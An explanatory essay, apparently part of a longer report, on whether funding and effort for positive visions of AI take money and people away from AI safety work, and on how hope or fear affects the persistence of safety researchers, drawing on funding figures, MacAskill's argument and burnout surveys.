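Safety funders spend much more. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to AI safety work in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what 13 funders, including Coefficient Giving, expect to give in 2026.

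| | Amount | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Challenge, 2026 | $10,000 | Announced |
| Keep The Future Human contest | Over $100,000 | Announced |
| Future Vision XPRIZE | $3.5 million | Announced |
| Coefficient Giving, 2025 | $351 million | Its own total |
| Coefficient Giving, 2026 | Over $1 billion | Its own forecast |
| All 13 safety funders, 2026 | About $1.85 billion | Sum of forecasts and guesses |

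At $1.85 billion a year, safety funders give away $10,000 about every three minutes, and the cost of the whole XPRIZE every 17 hours.

The total is rough. Manifund calls many of its numbers best guesses, and some money appears twice because one funder gives to another. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the total but has not published a list of its safety grants. Even if the true total were half as large, the XPRIZE would come to less than 0.4% of it. The comparison leaves out the salaries of people who run hope programmes and whatever AI companies spend advertising the benefits of their products.

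Estimates of staff numbers are no more reliable. *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that the field has about 600 full-time equivalents in technical work and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. The count for each organisation is a guess based on team pages, LinkedIn and published research. A commenter noticed that the author kept revising the figures for past years upwards, and suggested that the true technical number might be 50% to 100% higher, or 900 to 1,200. *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (Olson, 2026), a Bloomberg column, suggests that everyone who works on safety at the AI companies might fit on one transatlantic flight.

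Nobody seems to have counted the people who work on positive visions. If 20 people did so full-time, they would equal less than 2% of the estimated 1,100 people who work on safety.

### What the money and people would otherwise have done

The XPRIZE's backers include Google, the software company Salesforce and a talent agency. Google also funds some safety research, but its support for a feature film probably came from a different budget. The Future of Life Institute is more likely to have diverted money from risk reduction, because it exists to reduce extreme risks. But $100,000 is only about 1.4% of the $7.08 million in grants it listed for 2025, and the contest was partly risk work itself, since it asked entrants to think about keeping control of AI.

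If a safety funder had paid for the XPRIZE, the loss to risk reduction would not have been trivial. The XPRIZE costs as much as all 1,181 rapid grants that BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety, had made by November 2026. Those grants totaled $3.5 million. The $10,000 for the AI Futures Challenge would have paid for about three grants of average size.

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, however, says its safety work is limited by staff time rather than money, and that there are more promising projects than people to work on them. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a new grantmaker there would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when the organisation hires one fewer, that money usually goes unspent for another year. A commenter doubted this, naming five organisations that could each use another $10 million. The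 reply was that some of them might not meet the standard for funding and others were waiting to be assessed.

If this is right, a talented grantmaker who chose to run a hope programme instead could delay grants worth more than eight times the cost of the XPRIZE. But positive visions probably attract few people in that position. The AI Futures Challenge welcomed students and beginners, and many AI safety fellowships turn away more than 97% of their applicants. The displacement claim is most plausible for experienced managers and researchers, because the field is short of them.

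The budget is also growing. Coefficient Giving expects new donors but doesn't know how much they will give or when. *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) gives an idea of the possible scale. Some of these donors may come because a positive vision interested them in AI, and the vision would then add to the money available for safety.

Spending to bring about a good future may compete with safety work more than spending to describe one. The OpenAI Foundation's priorities include curing diseases and what it calls AI resilience, which covers model safety and defences against biological and cyber attacks. It plans to invest more than $1 billion over a year across its programmes. Manifund guesses that $250 million will go to safety, which would be about a quarter of the total. Research on cures and research on alignment could compete for money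 within that budget. But it is unclear whether the foundation would spend more on safety if it cared less about disease.

### MacAskill's argument for moving effort on purpose

Some people think effort should move from risk reduction to work on good futures. In *Better Futures* (2025), a series of essays written partly with Fin Moorhouse, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives deserves about as much priority as making sure it survives.

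He treats the expected value of the future as the product of two numbers, S and F. S is the chance that humanity gets through this century without an existential catastrophe, including an AI takeover. F is how good the future will be on average if humanity does, as a share of the best feasible future.

In his example, MacAskill sets S at 80% and F at 10%, which are close to his own views. The future is then worth 0.8 × 0.1, or 8% of the best feasible one. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk.

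The table shows how the ratio changes with other numbers. The last two rows use worse odds of survival than MacAskill considers.

| S | F | Gain from certain survival | Gain from the best future | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.90 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.72 | 36 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 0.175 | 0.325 | 1.9 |
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 2.3 |
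| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.08 | 0.4 |

MacAskill bases the 80% on surveys of AI researchers and forecasters. The calculation treats every future after a catastrophe as worth nothing. *Supplement* (MacAskill 2026), the formal version of the argument, counts a future as lost only if its value is within 0.1 percentage points of zero. An AI takeover that left a future worth 1% of the best one would therefore count as survival, and preventing it would count as improving the future.

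Choosing 10% requires assuming much more, because the figure depends on what makes a future valuable. The best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. MacAskill thinks that a world like ours without its obvious flaws, where people have plenty of what they want, might still fall far short of that. Someone who thinks such a world would be nearly as good as possible should choose a much higher F.

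In Jones's model, with γ at 2, a year of life today already has six sevenths, or 86%, of its maximum value. If F is 0.86 and S is 0.8, the loss from not surviving is 0.17 and the loss from falling short is 0.11. Jones's function covers only what a person gets from consumption, whereas MacAskill also cares about things like whether people treat digital minds well. Still, the figure of 36 depends as much on a disputed view of value as on any forecast about AI.

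### Objections to moving effort

Many people who work on alignment think the odds of survival are far worse than 80%. Lower odds weaken MacAskill's argument, but falling short remains the larger loss as long as the probability of survival (S) is higher than the value of a surviving future on his scale (F). A pessimist who puts S at 20% and F at 10% still gets a ratio above 2.

However, the size of a problem doesn't show how much good another dollar or researcher would do. Extinction risk may be easier to reduce, because almost everyone wants to avoid dying. In *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), the commenter OscarD argued that preventing extinction would therefore attract more allies, while work on humanity's long-term values would be more neglected. MacAskill accepted this framing. Based on how Americans value their own safety, he estimates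 that the United States should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone in the country. He sees no comparable demand for, say, using resources outside the solar system wisely. A single foundation can also pay for alignment research, but rights for AI systems or rules for space would need laws and perhaps treaties.

MacAskill guesses that work on flourishing is 10 to 100 times as neglected as work on survival and 10 to 100 times harder to make progress on, so these two factors roughly cancel out. He also guesses that the problem of flourishing is about 100 times as large as that of survival. Combining the extremes of these ranges implies that an extra dollar for flourishing is 10 to 1,000 times as valuable as one for survival. But he claims only that the two kinds of work are comparable in value, which suggests that he doesn't trust the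 guesses enough to multiply them.

Improvements, unlike extinction, may also be temporary, because a later generation could abandon a good law or a wiser set of values. Suppose a campaign would raise F from 10% to 12.5%, but its effects had only a one in five chance of lasting. Its expected gain would then be 0.8 × 0.025 × 0.2, or 0.004, a fifth of the gain from removing the risk of catastrophe. MacAskill answers that advanced AI could soon give people much more control over the future, so that whatever they set up would be harder to undo; if he is right, their mistakes would be harder to undo too.

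A more immediate problem is that work in these neglected areas might take years to produce results, as MacAskill admits. He also says the work looks better if AGI is at least three years away. Coefficient Giving thinks transformative AI may arrive within the next few years. Anyone who shares that view would find it hard to justify moving an experienced alignment researcher into a new field now.

MacAskill's argument could draw people away from risk reduction more directly than a film prize, because he thinks work on good futures suits people in and around effective altruism, the movement that supplies many AI safety staff. But much of the work he recommends would also make AI less dangerous, including preventing AI-enabled coups, slowing the growth of AI capabilities and deciding what values AI systems should have. In *Discussion Thread* (2025), Owen Cotton-Barratt partly rejected the choice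 between working on survival and working on a better future, because a lot of work affects both.

The argument also gives little support to essays like Amodei's. MacAskill thinks we know almost nothing about what the best future would look like, and writes that "committing today to some particular vision would be a great mistake". He would aim for "viatopia", a state in which society can find its way to a very good future. He thinks it would probably combine very low existential risk with many moral views and open options. A funder who accepted this could spend more on preventing coups without funding any stories about abundance.

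### Whether fear of extinction crowded out other concerns

Critics have also accused people who warn about catastrophic risk of diverting attention from other problems. In spring 2023, the Future of Life Institute called for a pause in training the most powerful AI models, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton left Google to warn about the technology, and hundreds of experts signed the statement on extinction. Critics such as Meredith Whittaker complained that this "ghost story" was taking attention from harms AI was already causing, such as bias and lost jobs.

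Later that year, someone who works on AI governance checked this claim in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. President Biden's October executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Critics of AI such as Whittaker gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of warnings than before it. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year.

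The post also used Google searches since January 2022 to estimate how interest in extinction risk affected interest in other topics, after adjusting for interest in AI generally. When searches about extinction risk rose by one standard deviation, searches for the Algorithmic Justice League rose by 0.3 (95% confidence interval 0.1 to 0.5) and searches about copyright fell by 0.3 (0.1 to 0.4). Most other effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Searches about copyright were still higher after the warnings than before, presumably for other reasons.

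None of this is strong evidence, because many things could have affected both kinds of search, and funders may take longer than a few months to change their priorities. There was also one sign of crowding out at the British government's AI Safety Summit that November, where three of the four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said other bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

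Still, the findings agree with Hoes and Gilardi's experiments. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan has also since said that he was wrong to think extinction risk was a distraction. He says that campaigns against present harms and campaigns against extinction have often helped each other. This is plausible, because someone who learns that companies release biased systems has a reason to doubt that they will handle more powerful ones safely. Both campaigns can also ask for the same things, such as outside testing. Some safety advocates disagree because they think politicians who dislike campaigns about bias now distrust anything called AI safety.

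This evidence suggests that time spent on a positive vision need not reduce time spent on danger. But it doesn't show that hope and worry reinforce each other as two worries do. Bias and extinction are both reasons to be cautious about AI, while a cure for Alzheimer's disease is a reason to want AI sooner. If bad news about one use of AI makes people more suspicious of other uses, good news could make them less suspicious. Finucane and colleagues found this effect with nuclear power and food preservatives.

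Budgets show no obvious sign so far that work on good futures takes money from risk reduction. Coefficient Giving's commitments to AI safety were on track to grow about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while Amodei's and Altman's essays were circulating, though the commitments might have grown faster without the essays. Researchers could investigate further with Manifund's Trace database, which covers more than 4,900 safety grants by over 800 funders. They could check whether funders that began to pay for positive visions then increased their safety grants more slowly than similar funders did. To find out whether this work takes people from risk reduction, the prize organisers could ask entrants what they would otherwise have done with the time.

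## Whether hope keeps researchers and campaigners at work

A positive vision could also increase the effort that goes into reducing risk by keeping people who already do this work from giving up. Their persistence matters because one letter to a member of parliament will achieve very little, and researchers need years to become good at alignment. Defenders of positive visions mostly argue this from their own experience, and there is little data to check it against.

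### A smaller picture of the benefits

Rudolf and Florence think the AI safety field has lost some of the hope it began with. Yudkowsky and others started it on a mailing list where they discussed an explosion of machine intelligence and the colonisation of the universe, and they hoped for both. The field's picture of the benefits has shrunk as AI has come closer, partly, they think, because the most pessimistic researchers are busy trying to prevent extinction. They add that people in policy avoid talking about space colonies because they don't want to look weird, and that recent progress has pushed the field towards practical machine-learning research.

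The AI safety field has grown to an estimated 1,100 full-time staff even as its vision of the future has shrunk, so many people evidently join without the promise of a grand future such as space colonies. Money and the success of ChatGPT probably explain much of this growth, and growth alone doesn't show that people stay.

The danger itself can be exciting. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviews people for the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, felt a "high" when she first became convinced that existential risks were real. She had learned something important, and she could work on a problem that few people took seriously. Therapists who treat people in the field told her this reaction was common. Her excitement came from the chance to help, and she didn't mention picturing the world afterwards.

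In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology*, Nielsen (2024) makes a more demanding case for optimism. Nielsen is a scientist who worked on AI for several years and then began to doubt whether he should be doing science at all. He considered changing careers, campaigning against AI and taking down his online book about neural networks. He wanted to avoid what he calls an "xrisk despondency trap" because he believes optimists make the future, since they have the vision and drive to act.

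Nielsen distinguishes wise optimists from foolish ones. A foolish optimist denies the risk, like a cancer patient who chooses to be positive and carries on as if nothing were wrong. A wise optimist studies the danger until she has taken it in, and looks for ways to overcome it. Nielsen also describes a wonderful future at some length, but doesn't say how likely it is. He thinks forecasts encourage people to watch AI as outsiders when they should see themselves as protagonists.

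This kind of optimism would be hard to mistake for complacency, but few optimistic writers ask as much of their readers. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* doesn't mention alignment. Nielsen's claim that wise optimists tend to make good futures is also hard to test, since people may decide who was wise only after seeing how things turned out.

His own crisis raises a problem for the whole argument about motivation, because keeping people at work reduces risk only if their work does. He lost heart because he feared that his technical work was making the danger worse, and if he was right, losing heart was useful.

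### Working without expecting to succeed

In April 2022, Yudkowsky announced that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had adopted a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity was not going to solve alignment, and that people should instead try to help it die with slightly more dignity. The post appeared on April Fools' Day, but Ladish (2022) points out in *Don’t die with dignity; instead play to your outs* that Yudkowsky had said almost all of it on other days.

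In Yudkowsky's scheme, people earn dignity by improving humanity's odds of survival, however bad those odds are, so despite the title he was not advising people to give up. If the chance of survival is p, the odds are p/(1 − p), and each doubling of the odds counts as one bit of dignity. The table shows how much one bit raises the chance of survival.

| Chance of survival before | Chance after the odds double | Gain in percentage points |
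|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | 2% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | 99.5% | 0.5 |

Yudkowsky wanted a goal that people could still make progress towards when success looked out of reach, so he proposed measuring progress in bits, where one bit is a doubling of the odds of survival. A researcher who counts percentage points instead will find that doubling the odds is 17 times as valuable when the chance of survival is 50% as when it is 1%, and she may see little reason to continue at 0.1%. If she counts bits, doubling the odds is worth the same whatever the starting chance.

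The table also shows when hope about the outcome should make people work harder. If the researcher raises her estimate of survival from 1% to 10%, doubling the odds becomes about eight times as valuable, but if she raises it from 50% to 90%, doubling them becomes less than a third as valuable. So a deep pessimist who becomes more hopeful has a reason to do more, while someone who thought the odds were even has a reason to do less. This assumes that the same work doubles the odds wherever they start, which may not be true.

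Yudkowsky argued that needing to feel hopeful harms people's judgement, because they start to assume away bad news, reasoning each time that if it were true they would be doomed anyway. Someone who assumes away five separate difficulties, each with an even chance of being real, is planning for a world with about a 3% chance of existing. Kokotajlo made a similar complaint about the worldbuilding contest.

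Yudkowsky did not entirely follow his own log-odds measure in deciding how hard to work. He wrote that he had worked hardest when survival seemed about 50% likely, because effort mattered most then, and had partly burned himself out. By 2022 he was taking some time off and trying a little less hard.

Ladish accepted the strategy but disliked the name, which reminded him of a terminally ill patient who has stopped fighting. He preferred an expression from card games, where a player who is losing badly "plays to her outs" by working out which cards could still save her and playing as if one of them will come. He also wrote that he enjoys thinking about a "glorious transhumanist future" and that focusing on it helps him get up each morning.

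Ladish's account fits what defenders of positive visions predict, and it comes from someone who was willing to consider terrible odds. But it is hard to reconcile with Oettingen's research, in which pleasant fantasies lowered people's energy. Perhaps a goal that someone returns to every morning works differently from a few minutes of daydreaming, or perhaps Ladish would have got up anyway. He said he didn't know how many people would respond as he did.

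In the comments, Ladish said a leading alignment researcher had told him the day before that Yudkowsky's constant talk of failing plans had hurt their motivation. The researcher was discouraged by hearing that their work would be useless, which is different from hearing that the danger is great.

Commenters also objected to Ladish's version, because a card player knows which cards would save her, but nobody knows what would save humanity from a misaligned AI. People might therefore bet everything on a plan that can't work, or do something reckless because they believe it is the only chance left. One commenter defended the original phrase because people may be able to tell which of two plans is more dignified, and so choose the better one, even when both seem to have no chance of success.

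*Death and Desperation*, another post, warned that Yudkowsky's stance was making some vulnerable readers dangerously desperate, and that violence might start to appeal to them. If so, a hopeless message could lead to harmful action as well as inaction. According to *Mental Health and the Alignment Problem*, many people in the community responded by publishing their own ways of coping. These people were still engaged enough to write, so their posts can't show how many readers gave up.

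By April 2024, MIRI had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time, but relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to a long halt to frontier AI development (MIRI, 2024). It kept supporting some technical research and made public communication and policy its top priority. This is some evidence that people can persist after losing hope in their original plan, although in this case they did so by moving to work they thought had a better chance.

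### Useful work and good company

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who wrote *Concrete Reasons for Hope about AI* in 2023, thought the evidence was compatible with anything from a 15% to a 95% chance that AI would disempower humanity this century, but still said he felt optimistic. When a reader asked him to also list the truths he had left out because they didn't encourage hope, he replied that hope is an "attitude to the facts, not a claim about the facts", and that he found it credible that the chance of human extinction in his lifetime was 95%.

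He was optimistic because he liked the growing group of people working on the problem, saw plenty of work still to do, and was fairly confident that at least some of it would help. His optimism did not depend on confidence that things would turn out well.

As with hope about the climate, a survey that asked researchers only whether they were hopeful would mix these things up. The difference also affects what a positive vision can do. Amodei wrote his because he thought fear was not enough to motivate people, but he could have offered them something other than cured diseases. A researcher who doubts that her work is useful might get more from a clear account of which experiments have succeeded, and a lonely campaigner might get more from a monthly meeting.

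The difference could determine whether the letter-writer is still writing in five years. Reading Amodei's essay may remind her why the future matters, but she can't learn from it whether her member of parliament read her last letter. A reply from his office, or a friend who also writes, might do more to keep her writing.

### Burnout and thoughts of leaving

The best available figures on distress in the field come from a small survey by the team of Spencer Greenberg, founder of the website Clearer Thinking. Between 60 and 110 people answered each question. They worked on existential risk, AI safety, animal welfare and similar causes, were mostly between 25 and 45, and had typically been in their field for less than ten years. The table gives the shares reported in *Spencer Greenberg on staying sane while trying to save the world* (Rodriguez, 2026), an 80,000 Hours podcast episode in which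 Greenberg discussed the survey with Rodriguez.

| Problem connected with the work | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Difficulty switching off | 68% |
| Impostor syndrome | 60% |
| Burnout | 59% |
| Guilt | 56% |
| Anxiety or worry | 54% |
| Loneliness or isolation | 32% |
| Hopelessness or depression | 29% |
| Fear of death | 22% |

Few respondents seemed to have a clinical anxiety or depressive disorder. But 52% said that such problems made them at least moderately less effective, and 45% had considered cutting back or leaving.

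Hopelessness can't explain all of this. Even if everyone who reported hopelessness or depression had also considered cutting back or leaving, more than a third of those who had considered it would have had other reasons, though this figure is approximate because not everyone answered every question. The most common problems concern rest and self-confidence, and a picture of a good future would not obviously help with either. It might even make them worse, since someone who already feels guilty about taking a weekend off could feel guiltier after reading that a galactic civilisation depends on her work.

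The survey is weak evidence about the whole field. Clearer Thinking appears to have recruited for it through an open invitation, which also welcomed people working in climate change and global health, as well as people who had left such work. People who were struggling may have been more eager to respond, and those who had left may never have seen the invitation. Even in a random sample of 80 people, a result of 29% would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. Young people in competitive jobs with short contracts often report the same problems, so the danger of AI may not be the main cause.

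Greenberg thinks fear can't sustain people for years because it prepares them for a short burst of action. He borrows a distinction between "dirty fuel", such as guilt and harsh self-criticism, and "clean fuel", such as curiosity, excitement and working with others. Dirty fuel often works for a while, but it does a lot of psychological harm. An attractive vision of the future might provide clean fuel, but so might an interesting research problem.

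Colleagues can help, but Greenberg warns that people in a community that admires hard work may compete over who can push themselves hardest. Respondents who had tried therapy, medication or talking with friends and family were especially likely to name these among the things that helped most. Some respondents said starting concrete work had made them less anxious, which fits the idea that people can bear a danger better when doing something about it.

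Greenberg's advice about fear of extinction is closer to Yudkowsky's position than to Amodei's. He recommends acceptance, and gives the example of a patient who accepts that they are probably dying and does everything possible to improve their odds. He adds that anyone who isn't certain of doom has some room for hope.

A survey taken once can't show who stays in the work. The climate experiments help little, since few of them measured engagement later. The campaign against nuclear tests lasted long enough to be informative, but it collapsed after a partial victory, and despair doesn't seem to have been the main reason.

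A better study would follow newcomers to AI safety for several years. Every six months, researchers would ask them how likely they think a catastrophe is, whether they believe their own work helps, and whether they have colleagues they can rely on. They would also record who left and what those people did next. Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of the more hopeful half left within two years, compared with 30% of the less hopeful half. The study would need about 580 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference. That is more than half of the field's estimated full-time staff, so the study would probably have to include students and volunteers.

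Hope might result from good work rather than cause people to stay in the field. Training programmes could test this by randomly assigning participants to monthly discussions of good futures, monthly meetings with a mentor, or neither. If mentoring kept more people in the field than the discussions did, defenders of positive visions would have to explain why hope about the outcome deserves so much attention.

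### Quitting in alarm

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned in a post on X that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years researching how to train AI models, mostly at OpenAI. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his shares. He told Axios that he had not seen the company compromise on safety, but expected pressure to race would make companies cut corners.

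Coxon remained active despite his alarm, giving up money and urging other researchers to act. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that Coxon asked them whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway" or call for different conditions.

The attitude he was criticising is a form of fatalism. Defenders of positive visions usually worry that fatalists will stop trying to reduce the risk, but a fatalist at an AI company can also carry on building, on the grounds that somebody else would do it otherwise. Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI, similarly said that commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors keep companies building AI even though they believe it could cause human extinction.

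Other alarmed employees stayed, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He publicly agreed with Coxon that AI could kill everyone, and put the chance at more than 10% within a decade. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

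Some people who agreed about the danger resigned, while others signed a letter or kept working on alignment. How hopeful they were may have mattered less than where they thought they could be useful. Coxon was helping to make models more capable, so he could stop contributing to the race by leaving. Hubinger would have had to give up his work on making them safe if he had left.

Hope does not necessarily lead people to stay at frontier AI companies. Fortune (2026) reported in January that the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio had become more optimistic because he saw a possible technical solution, a system with no goals of its own that only makes honest predictions. In October, he urged safety-minded staff to leave those companies.

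Forlini (2026) complained that Coxon's warning left the public anxious without telling them what to do. Coxon had given AI researchers a choice they could act on, but the letter-writer doesn't work at Anthropic, so she can't resign from it. Experiments on frightening messages suggest that the warning could still have a small effect on her, and that the effect would have been larger if Coxon had named a law to ask for and explained why that law would work.

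These cases can't settle whether hope or fear keeps people going, because they are known only through the people who spoke out. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, asks why Coxon's warning spread when so many similar ones had not. The warning had more than 150 million views by 10 September. An employee who read the same warnings, decided nothing could be done and went back to work would not have made the news, nor would a safety researcher who quietly burned out and moved to another industry.

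It is also unclear what Coxon and his colleagues felt before they acted. Some may have joined an AI company because a positive vision attracted them, and become alarmed only after joining. Others may have been frightened from the start. A fair comparison would begin with everyone who worked at the companies at the start of 2026, including those who neither resigned nor signed anything. It would use what they had said about their hopes at that time.
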